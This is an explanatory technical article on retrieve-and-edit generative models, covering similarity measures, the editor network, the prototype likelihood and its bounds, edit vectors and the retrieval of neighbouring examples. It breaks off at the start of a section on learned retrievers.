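# Retrieve-and-edit generative models: how they condition on training examples, and what the evidence shows

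## Generating by editing a stored example: the basic ideas

A generative model is a program that learns from examples how to produce new ones like them. A retrieve-and-edit model does this by taking a sentence from its training set and changing it. Most other generative models of text write each sentence from scratch, one word at a time. *Generating Sentences by Editing Prototypes* (Guu, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with sentences in the style of restaurant reviews. A retrieve-and-edit model can turn "The food here is not worth the drama" into "The food is not worth the price" by dropping "here" and replacing "drama" with "price".

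The starting sentence is called the prototype. The retriever picks it from the training set, and the editor writes the new sentence. The same scheme could apply to computer programs, images or molecules.

### How far apart two sentences are

A prototype is useful only if it is close to what the model has to produce, so these systems need a measure of closeness. Jaccard distance treats each sentence as a set of words and asks how much the two sets overlap:

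$$d_J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the two restaurant sentences share five words (the, food, is, not, worth) out of eight distinct words, so their Jaccard distance is 3/8. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets of words to 1 for sets with no word in common. Guu and colleagues define a target sentence's neighbourhood, the set of its possible prototypes, as the training sentences less than 0.5 away from it, so the two restaurant sentences are close enough for one to be a prototype for the other.

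Jaccard distance ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are at distance 0. Edit distance, which does depend on order, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For the restaurant pair it is 2, because we delete "here" and replace "drama" with "price". Longer sentences tend to need more edits, so *Towards Example-Based NMT with Multi-Levenshtein Transformers* (2023), a paper on machine translation, divides the distance by the length of the longer sentence and subtracts the result from 1. That gives the restaurant pair a similarity of 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

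Neither measure knows anything about meaning. Inserting "not" into a long sentence barely moves it by either one.

### What the editor does

The editor is usually an encoder-decoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prototype into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. The decoder writes the output from left to right. At each step, it uses a vector that summarises the output so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

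Attention connects the decoder to the encoder. At each step the network computes a score $s_i$ by comparing the decoder's vector with each of the encoder's vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, $a_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and uses the weighted average $\sum_i a_i h_i$ to help predict the next word. Once the decoder has written "The food is not", most of the weight should fall on the prototype's "worth", which makes "worth" the likely next word.

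At the last word, something has to shift the output from "drama" towards "price". In the model of Guu and colleagues, a randomly drawn edit vector does this by specifying what kind of change to make. When the output has to satisfy a request, the request can guide the edit instead. *A Retrieve-and-Edit Framework for Predicting Structured Outputs* (Hashimoto, Guu and colleagues, 2018) generates program code from an English description, and its editor takes both the description and the retrieved example as input. The editor also has a copy mechanism, a part of the network that can output a token taken directly from the prototype. This helps with tokens such as variable names, which a decoder would rarely produce on its own.

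### Likelihood, perplexity and BLEU

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sentence. The likelihood of a text is the probability that the model gives it, and the standard test is to compute this on held-out text, which the model did not see in training. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter, work through a small case with a model that predicts each word from the previous one, using counts from 9,332 queries to a restaurant information system. The probability of "I want English food" is a product of five factors, one for each word and one for the end of the sentence:

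$$0.25 \times 0.33 \times 0.0011 \times 0.5 \times 0.68 \approx 0.000031$$

A text's probability shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers convert likelihood into perplexity, $p(w_1, \dots, w_N)^{-1/N}$, which averages over the $N$ predictions. In this example, perplexity is about 8, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin warn that test sentences get artificially high probabilities if they are also in the training set. This is a clear risk for a model that keeps its training set and can look up sentences in it.

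Perplexity says little about whether a particular output is right. For tasks with a correct answer, the usual score is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), devised for machine translation. It compares the output with one or more human-written references by counting n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it takes the fraction of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference, giving no n-gram credit more often than it occurs in any single reference. Without that cap, the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat". With the cap it scores 2/7. The four fractions $p_1$ to $p_4$ then combine as

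$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $BP$ is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, with $c$ the total length of the output and $r$ that of the references over the whole test set. The scale runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply by 100. Papineni and colleagues found that a human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and only 0.2571 against two, so it is risky to compare BLEU scores across test sets.

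BLEU gives credit for copying, a weakness that matters a good deal for retrieval. Suppose the correct output is "The food is not worth the price", and a system returns the prototype unchanged, including its complaint about the drama. Its four fractions are 6/8, 4/7, 2/6 and 1/5, and its BLEU is about 0.41, even though it gets the one informative word wrong. Papineni and colleagues caution that scores on single sentences often differ from human judgement. Averaging over a corpus helps, but it does not remove the credit for copying. Any claim about editing therefore needs a comparison with a system that returns the retrieved prototype unchanged.

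### Origins in translation and image captioning

The idea is decades older than neural editors. Nagao (1984), in *A Framework of a Mechanical Translation between Japanese and English*, argued that people translate simple sentences by analogy with ones they know, without deep grammatical analysis, and proposed that machines do the same. Somers (1998), in *"New paradigms" in MT*, a survey of the work that followed, describes Nagao's best-known example. The system stores "A man eats vegetables" and "Acid eats metal" with their Japanese translations, which use *taberu* for eating food and *okasu* for corroding. Given "He eats potatoes", it consults a thesaurus, finds that "he" is near "man" and "potatoes" near "vegetables", and puts the new words into the stored translation with *taberu*. For "Sulphuric acid eats iron", it uses the translation with *okasu*. If the thesaurus check fails, the system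 produces no translation.

Translation memories, which store sentence pairs so that translators can look up earlier translations of similar sentences, date from about the same time. According to Somers, a translation memory leaves the editing to a human, while example-based machine translation has to automate it. Somers considered extracting and recombining the right fragments arguably the hardest step, and noted that it had received much less attention than matching. This step is easier in English than in many languages. "The handsome boy", for example, can be subject or object without changing form, but in a language that marks these roles with endings, the system may have to alter the borrowed phrase.

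Later neural systems also perform this step. *Optimizing example selection for retrieval-augmented machine translation with translation memories* (2024) describes a network that edits several retrieved translations together. It deletes tokens from each, inserts placeholders, merges the results position by position, and then predicts a word for every placeholder. The paper's example uses two French sentences as prototypes, one about a cat asleep on a bed and the other about a dog on a large rug.

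Editing stored examples also developed separately in image captioning. *Domain-Independent Captioning of Domain-Specific Images* (Mason, 2013) used more than 14,000 captioned pictures of women's shoes. For a new picture, the system took a caption sentence from a shoe of similar shape and deleted the words that did not fit. In one example, it correctly cut only "snake-embossed leather" from a sentence that began "Shimmering snake-embossed leather upper". *Generalizing Image Captions for Image-Text Parallel Corpus* (Kuznetsova, Ordonez and colleagues, 2013) trimmed captions in a collection of a million so that they would transfer better to other pictures. Judges preferred the trimmed caption to the original 81.75% of the time, but they preferred captions shortened by people to the automatically trimmed ones in 81% of cases.

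### Why editing might help, and why it might not

The main attraction of editing a stored example is that the example is a good starting point. Neural language models of the time tended to favour bland output such as "I don't know". Guu and colleagues point out that sentences from a corpus are already grammatical and varied, and have no bias towards being short or vague. Translators had seen the same advantage. Somers quotes Peter Arthern, an early proponent of translation memories, who noted in 1981 that all the retrieved passages would be grammatically correct.

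Another argument for editing is that small changes should be easier to learn than whole sentences. In a corpus of Yelp restaurant reviews, Guu and colleagues found that 70% of the test sentences were within Jaccard distance 0.5 of some training sentence, even though almost none was a verbatim repeat. An editor that has learned only small changes could therefore cover much of such a test set. Hashimoto and colleagues make a similar case for code, since programmers routinely adapt what they find on Stack Overflow. The argument is plausible, but still a hypothesis. An editor also has to work out which parts of the prototype to keep, which a model writing from scratch does not.

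Editing can also damage good grammar. In one of the failures that Kuznetsova and colleagues show, "Pillbox in field behind a pub car park" became "Pub car".

The more basic difficulty is that the store may hold nothing suitable. Mason's system could only delete, so it could not turn a poor retrieved sentence into an accurate caption. More flexible editors have the problem in a milder form. Guu and colleagues acknowledge that their model alone gives no probability to sentences too unlike everything in the training set, and they add a conventional language model as a fallback. A retrieved item can also be well formed but wrong. *MIRAGE-CAD* (2026), which generates programs for computer-aided design, treats retrieval as a strong reference method but notes that a retrieved construction may run without errors and still produce a part of the wrong scale.

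A generator can also copy training examples without being given a prototype. *Generating Natural Questions About an Image* (2016) cites a finding that up to 80% of the captions from a near state-of-the-art generator were identical to captions in its training set. Copying may even help on automatic metrics. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (2015) reused whole captions from similar images, choosing the one most typical of the candidates, and scored as well as many systems that wrote new ones. The scores alone don't show whether the reused captions were good or the metrics failed to distinguish them from better ones.

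### Three things "generalisation" can mean

Whether editing helps a model generalise depends on the kind of generalisation. The least demanding kind is handling new samples from the training distribution, such as new restaurant reviews after training on restaurant reviews. Held-out perplexity measures how well a model does this.

Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that the model has seen separately. *EBMT Seen as Case-based Reasoning* (Somers, 2001) gives the example of a system that stores "She has big feet" with its Japanese translation. If the system also has the Japanese words for "he", "blue" and "eyes", it can translate a sentence meaning "He has blue eyes" by replacing three words, even though it has never seen that combination.

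In low-resource learning, the model has few training examples, either for the whole task or for some category within it. The hope is that edited copies of those examples can serve as useful additional training data.

Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others. An editor may predict new Yelp reviews well because most of them have a near neighbour in the training set. A test of compositional generalisation can withhold such neighbours, and a small training set has fewer of them.

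### Where the neighbours enter

Retrieve-and-edit models start from a retrieved example of the kind of output they will produce, such as a sentence when writing a sentence or a program when writing a program. Many language systems now retrieve documents for a different purpose, to get facts right. A Wikipedia passage may contain the answer to a question, but it is not a draft of the answer. *Retrieval-Enhanced Machine Learning*, a survey by Zamani, Diaz and colleagues (2022), treats the two uses separately, covering fact-finding under "knowledge grounding" and the editing of retrieved outputs in a section on memorisation.

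Even among systems that retrieve output-like items, the neighbours do quite different jobs:

- They can be a hidden starting point. Guu and colleagues draw a prototype at random, with no request to satisfy, and the probability of a sentence adds up all the prototypes that might have led to it.
- They can be extra input. For the request "Sum the first two elements in tmp", Hashimoto and colleagues might retrieve "Sum the first 5 items in Customers" with its code, and the editor reads the request and the retrieved pair together.
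- They can vote on the next token. A nearest-neighbour language model looks up stored contexts similar to the current one and mixes the words that followed them into its own prediction.
- They can be raw material for new training data. Zamani and colleagues describe a translation system with no paired texts to learn from. It retrieved a target-language sentence for each source sentence, edited it, and trained on the resulting pairs.
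- They can be examples in a prompt, where a large language model reads a few solved cases before the new one and its parameters stay as they were.

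## The probability model and how the editor is trained

Guu and colleagues draw the prototype $x'$ from the training set $D$ with every sentence equally likely. The editor then turns it into a new sentence $x$ with probability $p(x \mid x')$, so the total probability of $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} p(x \mid x')$$

The model's probability of generating a sentence $x$ is the average, over all training sentences, of the probability of editing that sentence into $x$. Guu and colleagues compare this to kernel density estimation, which estimates the distribution of numerical data by placing a small bump of probability on each data point and averaging the bumps. In their model, each bump is the editor's probability distribution over the sentences it could produce from one training sentence, and its shape is learned.

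Training should raise $\log p(x)$ for every training sentence (all logarithms here are natural), but computing $p(x)$ exactly requires too much computation. *Learning Sparse Prototypes for Text Generation* (He, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Neubig, 2020) reports that the larger Yelp dataset has 17 million sentences, so the exact calculation would take 17 million runs of the editor for a single sentence.

### From the full sum to a usable bound

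Most of those runs would be wasted, because most training sentences have almost no chance of turning into $x$. Guu and colleagues therefore keep only the terms in the neighbourhood $N(x)$, the training sentences that share enough words with $x$. No probability is negative, so dropping terms can only lower the total:

$$\log p(x) \ge \log\left[\frac{1}{|N(x)|} \sum_{x' \in N(x)} p(x \mid x')\right] + \log\frac{|N(x)|}{|D|}$$

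The first term is now the logarithm of an average. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside the sum gives a second, lower bound:

$$\log p(x) \ge \frac{1}{|N(x)|} \sum_{x' \in N(x)} \log p(x \mid x') + \log\frac{|N(x)|}{|D|}$$

Take a training set of 1,000 sentences in which $x$ has four neighbours:

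| Neighbour | Edit probability | Its logarithm | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 61.5% |
| 2 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 0.002 | −6.21 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 0.0005 | −7.60 | 1.5% |

The four edit probabilities sum to 0.0325. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the logarithm gives −10.33, the value of the restricted sum. The logarithms of the four probabilities average −5.58. Adding log(4/1000), which is −5.52, gives the Jensen bound of −11.10.

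The gap of 0.77 comes entirely from the differences among the four probabilities. Their ordinary average is 0.0081, but averaging their logarithms amounts to using the geometric mean, which is 0.0038. If all four neighbours had the same edit probability, the two means would be equal and there would be no gap. Leaving out the other 996 sentences causes a separate loss, which is usually small. Even if each had a one-in-a-million chance of being edited into $x$, including them would raise the logarithm of the restricted sum by only 0.03.

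Poor neighbours lower the Jensen bound much more than the restricted sum. A fifth neighbour with an edit probability of one in a million would leave the sum at −10.33 but lower the bound to −12.53. The two objectives also weight neighbours differently when training the editor. Under the restricted sum, each neighbour's weight in the update is proportional to its share of the sum, so neighbour 1 would get 61.5% and neighbour 4 would get 1.5%. Under the Jensen bound, each of the four gets a quarter, so the editor has to learn to produce $x$ from all its neighbours, including those that are poor starting points.

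Unequal weights can close the gap. If a model weights the neighbours by a distribution $q(x' \mid x)$, the bound becomes the weighted average of $\log p(x \mid x')$ minus a penalty for how far $q$ departs from the uniform choice over $D$. With the shares in the table as weights, the bound is exactly −10.33. He and colleagues train a retriever to supply $q$ instead of fixing the neighbourhood in advance. This makes optimisation harder, because a choice among sentences is discrete and the training signal can't pass through it directly. They therefore sample ten prototypes at a time and raise the probability of the more successful ones. They also warn that the retriever may settle on the same prototype for every sentence, or on a uniform choice, and they add terms to the training procedure to discourage this.

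### Training on pairs of neighbours

The term $\log(|N(x)|/|D|)$ doesn't depend on the editor's parameters, so training can ignore it. If all neighbourhoods also have the same size, the factor $1/|N(x)|$ is the same for every sentence and can go too. That leaves

$$\sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{x' \in N(x)} \log p(x \mid x')$$

*Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (Akyürek, Akyürek and Andreas, 2020) points out that this is the ordinary training objective of a sequence-to-sequence model, the kind of network used for translation. The encoder reads one neighbour, the decoder learns to write the other, and the objective no longer includes a sum over prototypes. Jaccard distance is symmetric, so each pair gives two training examples, one in which the editor learns to turn "drama" into "price" and one in which it learns the reverse.

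Real neighbourhoods differ in size. Without the factor $1/|N(x)|$, a stock phrase with 40 neighbours counts ten times as much in training as a sentence with four, and a sentence with none doesn't count at all. The equal-size assumption therefore biases the editor towards the most repetitive parts of the corpus, unless the designer restores the factor or samples the same number of neighbours for each sentence.

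Guu and colleagues' fallback for sentences without neighbours, a conventional language model, enters the formula as an empty prototype that the model draws with probability 0.1:

$$p(x) = 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} p(x \mid x') + 0.1 \cdot p_{\text{LM}}(x)$$

A sentence with no neighbours now scores 2.3 below the language model's own log-probability, while a sentence with good neighbours loses only about 0.1.

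The editor learns only from pairs of sentences, so changing the pairs changes what it learns. In *CEV-LM*, Moorjani, Krishnan and Sundaram (2024) use this to control properties of text such as "speed", which measures how quickly the content moves from one stretch of text to the next. They keep the architecture of Guu and colleagues but train only on pairs whose sentences differ in the chosen property by roughly the desired amount. The trained editor missed its targets by 15.5% on average, compared with 42.4% for the best of the four other methods they tried. Adjusting the edit vector as well reduced the error only to 14.9%, so most of the control came from choosing the pairs.

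### Why a sentence must not be its own prototype

A sentence is at distance 0 from itself, so a rule that admits everything closer than 0.5 also admits the sentence itself. If the full sum includes that case, an editor that returns every prototype unchanged gives each of the 1,000 training sentences a probability of 1/1000. The log-probability is −6.91, which is higher than the −10.33 in the example. When the training sentences are all different, no model can achieve a higher average log-likelihood on them, but this editor can never produce a new sentence. Kernel density estimation fails in the same way when its kernels shrink to spikes on the data points.

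Akyürek and colleagues note that the designer can rule out this trivial solution by hand, and He and colleagues do so by giving each sentence zero probability of being its own prototype during training, so that it has to be generated from a different sentence. The pairwise objective is less vulnerable than the full sum, because an editor that only copies would give zero probability to every pair of different sentences. But including identical pairs would still use some of the training on copying, which the editor doesn't need to practice. The editor of Guu and colleagues gave a higher probability to leaving a sentence unchanged than to any of the rewrites they tested, such as reordering clauses or switching between active and passive.

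Identical pairs are less of a problem when the editor also reads a request. Hashimoto and colleagues replaced a tenth of their training cases with ones where the request matched the retrieved example's request and the correct output was the retrieved output, unchanged. Removing these cases made little difference to the results, though the number of passes over the data then mattered more.

### The edit vector

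Many different sentences can come from one prototype. "The food here is not worth the drama" could end in "price", "wait" or "calories", and an editor that sees only the prototype has to spread its probability over all of them. The edit vector $z$ carries the choice, so that

$$p(x \mid x') = \int p_{\text{edit}}(x \mid x', z)\; p(z)\, dz$$

which is the average of the editor's probability over random draws of $z$. The distribution $p(z)$, called the prior, describes how the model draws the vector when it generates text. It picks a length uniformly between 0 and 10 and a direction uniformly from all possible directions. The decoder receives the vector at every step, alongside the previous word.

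The average over $z$ has no exact formula, and random draws estimate it badly. Suppose there were only ten possible vectors, all equally likely, and that one of them turned $x'$ into $x$ with probability 0.2 while the other nine each did so with probability one in a million. The average is 0.02, the figure for neighbour 1 in the table, but nine times out of ten, an estimate from a single random draw would be one in a million.

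During training, however, both sentences are known, and comparing them gives a good idea of which vectors would work. Guu and colleagues do this with an inverse editor, written $q(z \mid x', x)$. It collects the words that $x$ adds to the prototype and the words that it removes, looks up a vector for each, and sums the two groups separately:

$$f(x, x') = \sum_{w\ \text{inserted}} \Phi(w) \;\oplus\; \sum_{w\ \text{deleted}} \Phi(w)$$

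Here $\Phi(w)$ is the vector for word $w$, and $\oplus$ places the two sums end to end. For the restaurant pair, the first half is the vector for "price" and the second is the sum of the vectors for "here" and "drama". A pair that differs only in word order gives $f = 0$, so this summary can't describe a pure reordering. He et al. replace it with a recurrent network that reads the two sentences aligned word by word, with each position marked as an insertion, deletion, substitution or match.

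The inverse editor then adds noise to $f$. It draws the length uniformly from a short interval of width $\epsilon$ starting at the length of $f$ (capped so that the result never exceeds 10). It draws the direction from a von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly the counterpart of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

$$\text{vMF}(z; \mu, \kappa) = C_d(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa \mu^\top z}$$

The vector $\mu$ is the direction of $f$, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $C_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability equal to one. The concentration $\kappa$ sets the noise level. At $\kappa = 0$ every direction is equally likely, and as $\kappa$ grows the samples cluster more tightly around $\mu$.

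### The evidence lower bound

The inverse editor makes training possible through a second use of Jensen's inequality:

$$\log p(x \mid x') \ge \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x', x)}\left[\log p_{\text{edit}}(x \mid x', z)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(z \mid x', x) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term measures how well the editor reproduces $x$ when the inverse editor supplies the vector. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, which penalizes vectors that the prior would rarely produce.

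In the example with ten vectors, an inverse editor that always picks the useful one scores log 0.2, or −1.61, on the first term. Its penalty is log 10, or 2.30, because the prior would have picked that vector only one time in ten. Subtracting the penalty gives exactly log 0.02, or about −3.91. An inverse editor that drew all ten equally often would have no penalty but would score about −12.6.

Guu and colleagues obtain their full training objective by replacing each $\log p(x \mid x')$ in the pairwise objective with its ELBO. Each training step takes a pair, computes $f$, adds noise, runs the editor, and updates the editor and the word vectors $\Phi$. The training signal has to pass back through a random draw. The usual solution is the reparameterisation trick, which draws the randomness separately and combines it with $f$ using a differentiable formula.

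Because of these bounds, the model's reported perplexity is at least as high as its true perplexity. If $x$ in the earlier example has eight tokens, the restricted sum corresponds to a perplexity of 3.6 and the Jensen bound to 4.0. Guu and colleagues evaluate their model with the lower bound, while a conventional language model's likelihood is exact, so comparing the two puts the editing model at a disadvantage. He and colleagues use a tighter estimate based on 1,000 weighted samples, so their figures are hard to compare directly with those of Guu and colleagues.

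### Why the noise level is fixed

Models with a hidden vector often learn to ignore it, a problem called posterior collapse. In the usual design, the network that infers the vector also sets the level of its Gaussian noise. The easiest way to lower the KL penalty is then to make the vector's distribution match the prior for every example. Once that happens, the vector carries no information, the decoder learns to work without it, and training is unlikely to recover.

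With von Mises-Fisher noise and a fixed $\kappa$, there is no charge to save. The prior over directions is the same all round the sphere, so rotating $\mu$ can't change the divergence between the two distributions. Xu and Durrett (2018), in *Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders*, give it as a formula, which can be written

$$\text{KL} = \kappa A_d(\kappa) + \log C_d(\kappa) + \log S_d$$

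where $A_d(\kappa)$ is the average cosine between a sample and $\mu$, and $S_d$ is the surface area of the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The direction $\mu$ doesn't appear. *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders* (2018) gives an equivalent expression, and Xu and Durrett note that the one printed by Guu and colleagues is slightly off, by less than 5% in most cases. The error has no effect on training, since the term is constant either way. The charge for the vector's length is constant too, at $\log(10/\epsilon)$.

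Xu and Durrett tested the idea on language models without prototypes. When the decoder was not given its previous words and had to rely on the vector, fixed von Mises-Fisher noise cut perplexity from 379 to 262 on the Penn Treebank and from 256 to 134 on Yelp reviews. With an ordinary decoder, perplexity fell much less, from 109 to 98 on the Penn Treebank and from 55 to 54 on Yelp. A retrieve-and-edit model is closer to the ordinary case, because its decoder receives both its previous words and the prototype.

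A fixed, positive KL divergence guarantees that the inverse editor differs from the prior, but not that the vector is informative enough to be useful. The KL divergence is an upper limit on how much information the vector can carry about the edit, and at a given $\kappa$ this limit shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. At $\kappa = 25$, samples in 50 dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.42 with the intended direction, and the limit is nearly 5 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). In 600 dimensions, the average cosine is about 0.04 and the limit is about half a nat.

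Guu and colleagues start from word vectors with 300 entries, so two sums placed end to end have 600. They report perplexity for two settings, one of which is $\kappa = 25$. The length can add 2.3 nats if $\epsilon$ is 1, the value Akyürek and colleagues used when they rebuilt the vector. Naming one word out of a vocabulary of 10,000 takes 9.2 nats. At these settings the vector can influence the kind of change the editor makes, but it can't specify the word "price".

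This may be why the vector has mattered so little for prediction. Guu and colleagues got slightly better perplexity at $\kappa = 0$, where the vector's direction is pure noise. Akyürek and colleagues found that including the vector made no difference to accuracy on their tasks. Their main model omits it and is simply trained on pairs.

The von Mises-Fisher distribution is no longer the only practical choice where a spherical vector is useful. It requires Bessel functions, which are awkward to compute on graphics processors, and a sampler that repeatedly proposes and rejects candidates. In *Spherical Cauchy Variational Autoencoders*, Sablica and Hornik (2025) replace it with the spherical Cauchy distribution, which requires neither. They report that the layer using this distribution runs 4.2 times faster in 128 dimensions on an ordinary processor.

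### Writing and copying

Much of what an editor produces should come straight from the prototype. With attention alone, the decoder still has to pick each such word out of its whole vocabulary. The copy mechanism adds a direct route. In the version that See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built for summarising news articles, the network computes a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 at each step and mixes two distributions:

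$$P(w) = g \, P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1 - g) \sum_{i:\, w_i = w} a_i$$

$P_{\text{vocab}}$ is the decoder's usual distribution over the vocabulary, and $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$ of the source. For an editor, the source is the prototype. If a word occurs twice in the source, the model adds the weights of both positions.

Suppose the editor has written "The food is not", the gate $g$ is 0.3, the attention weight on "worth" is 0.9 and the vocabulary distribution gives "worth" a probability of 0.05. The mixture then gives "worth" a probability of 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.645. The final word, "price", isn't in the prototype, so its copy term is zero and its probability is $g$ times its vocabulary probability. The editor therefore has to learn to raise the gate where the prototype needs changing. For a rare name outside the vocabulary, only the copy term contributes. The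 gate's weights added only 1,153 parameters to the 21.5 million in See and colleagues' baseline.

Hashimoto and colleagues add 300 special tokens to the vocabulary, each meaning "copy the word at this position", and use a single distribution over these tokens and ordinary words instead of a separate gate. During training, a word's probability is the probability of writing it plus the probability of copying it. See and colleagues prefer the gate because it can raise or lower the probabilities of all the copied words at once. Akyürek and colleagues extend the gate so that the editor can also copy from its own earlier output and from more than one prototype.

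See and colleagues' results also show how strong plain copying can be. They scored summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a human-written summary on a scale of 0 to 100. The copy mechanism raised the score from 31.33 to 36.44, and adding a mechanism to reduce repetition raised it to 39.53. Returning the first three sentences of the article scored higher still, at 40.34.

### When the output has to answer a request

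For translation or code generation, the model needs the probability of an output given an input. From here on, $x$ is the input, such as a description of a function, and $y$ is the output, such as its code. Hashimoto and colleagues write the model as a sum over the training pairs that the retriever might return:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{(x', y') \in D} p_{\text{ret}}(x', y' \mid x) \; p_{\text{edit}}(y \mid x, x', y')$$

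A retriever that depends on the input replaces the uniform choice of prototype. In practice, Hashimoto and colleagues put all of the retriever's probability on a single pair, as most earlier systems did. The sum then has only one term, so training the editor is again ordinary sequence-to-sequence learning with a longer input.

The simplification makes the model depend on a single retrieved pair. Suppose the retriever gives three pairs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the editor would produce the right output from them with probabilities 0.02, 0.1 and 0.001. The full sum is about 0.042, and most of it comes from the second pair. A system that keeps only the top pair gets 0.02. The fixed choice also gives the retriever no training signal that the second pair would have been better, so Hashimoto and colleagues train their retriever separately, before the editor.

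In the unconditional model, the neighbourhood depends on the finished sentence, but a system answering a request doesn't yet have the output and can search only by the input. This is a problem because two similar requests may need quite different code. Akyürek and colleagues face it when they use their model for direct inference, because they trained it to generate whole input-output pairs from neighbouring pairs. They search by the input alone, sample several candidate outputs, score each with the training objective and return the best.

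Systems that retrieve documents for facts use the same sum. *REALM* (2020) treats the retrieved document as a hidden variable and sums the answer's probability over the documents that might have led to it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) limits the sum to the documents with the highest retrieval probabilities, and compares using one document for the whole output with allowing a different one for each token. In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025), a second retriever receives the correct answer during training, much as the inverse editor receives the finished sentence.

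The main alternative to the sum is to give the generator several retrieved items at once. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes FiD, a 2021 system that switched to this approach. *BERAG* (2026) treats joining the documents into one long input as the standard method, but returns to summing over single documents. An editor that reads two prototypes together can take part of its output from each, whereas in a sum each prototype has to be a workable starting point by itself.

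## How neighbours are chosen and sampled

An editor learns from pairs of similar examples, which researchers must first find. The 17 million sentences in the larger Yelp dataset form about 145 trillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Guu and colleagues instead use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts sentences into buckets so that similar sentences are likely to share one.

### Finding sentences that share words

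Minhashing is the version for sets of words. It puts the vocabulary in a random order and labels each sentence with whichever of its words comes first in that order. Two sentences get the same label exactly when the word that comes first among all their words appears in both. The chance of this is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both sentences, which is 1 minus the Jaccard distance. For the two restaurant sentences, it is 5/8.

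A match on one label is weak evidence that two sentences are similar, so a system uses many random orders. Suppose it gives each sentence ten keys, each made of three labels, and treats two sentences as candidates if all three labels match in at least one key. The restaurant pair matches on a given key with probability (5/8)³, or 0.24, and on at least one of the ten with probability 0.94. Two sentences that share only a tenth of their words have a 1% chance of becoming candidates. The system then computes exact distances only for the candidates. It misses some real neighbours, since a pair right at the 0.5 threshold has only a 74% chance of becoming candidates.

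Word overlap doesn't measure meaning, but sentences in a real corpus that share most of their words tend to mean similar things. Guu and colleagues give the example "my son enjoyed the delicious pizza". A set of reviews is much more likely to contain the same sentence with "macaroni" for "pizza" than with "hated" for "enjoyed". People who judged 250 neighbouring pairs from Yelp for the study considered 35.2% of them exact paraphrases and 84% at least roughly equivalent. Only 18 pairs (7.2%) contained a negation or a change of topic. This check covers only restaurant reviews, where people make the same few points about food, service and price, and the overlap threshold may work less well on more varied text. That would matter mainly for an editor whose changes should preserve meaning, and much less for predicting text.

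A fixed threshold also lets neighbourhoods differ in size, which biases training towards stock phrases. In a task where the model predicts a word's dictionary form and grammatical tags, Akyürek and colleagues instead rank the candidates and take the best four, however distant they are. The drawback is that an unusual example gets four poor prototypes instead of none.

### Similar outputs or similar inputs

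A system that answers requests can search only by the request once it is in use. The training data also includes the right answers, so designers can pair training examples by their requests or their answers.

In *Response Generation by Context-aware Prototype Editing* (2018), Wu, Wei and colleagues trained a chatbot on almost 20 million messages and replies from a Chinese discussion site. For each reply in the training set, they retrieved the 20 most similar replies and kept as prototypes those at a Jaccard distance between 0.3 and 0.7. The upper limit removes prototypes that are too different to edit, and the lower limit removes near-copies, which would teach the editor to change nothing.

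They also tried pairing examples with similar messages, but the editor always produced nonsense. Nearly identical messages can get unrelated replies, and the editor then has to learn to turn one reply into the other.

When the chatbot is in use, though, it can search only by message. In one example, the new message is about going to a vegan place for dessert, and the closest stored message is about eating tofu and vegetables at one. The stored reply calls raw green vegetables "very beneficial for your health", and the editor turns it into "Desserts are very bad for your health". Wu and colleagues guide the edit with a vector built from the words that differ between the two messages, since both messages are available in training and in use.

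The two replies in this example are at distance 6/11, well inside the range used for training. This isn't guaranteed, because pairs in use are matched by message and their replies may be very different, whereas training pairs have similar replies even though their messages may not be similar at all.

Later systems try to narrow this gap. In *Hindsight* (2021), which retrieves passages to support open-ended writing, a second retriever sees the correct output during training, and the ordinary retriever learns to imitate its choices from the input alone. The system in *Generate-and-Retrieve* (Zemlyanskiy, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) searches by input, drafts an answer, and then searches again for examples whose outputs resemble the draft. The paper applies this method to semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal query or command, and reports the best results at the time on several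 tasks with few training examples. A bad draft can cause the second search to return unsuitable examples.

### A retriever trained to find editable examples

Hashimoto and colleagues also search by input, but they learn the distance measure. It is meant to treat two inputs as close only if the output of one is easy to edit into the output of the other.

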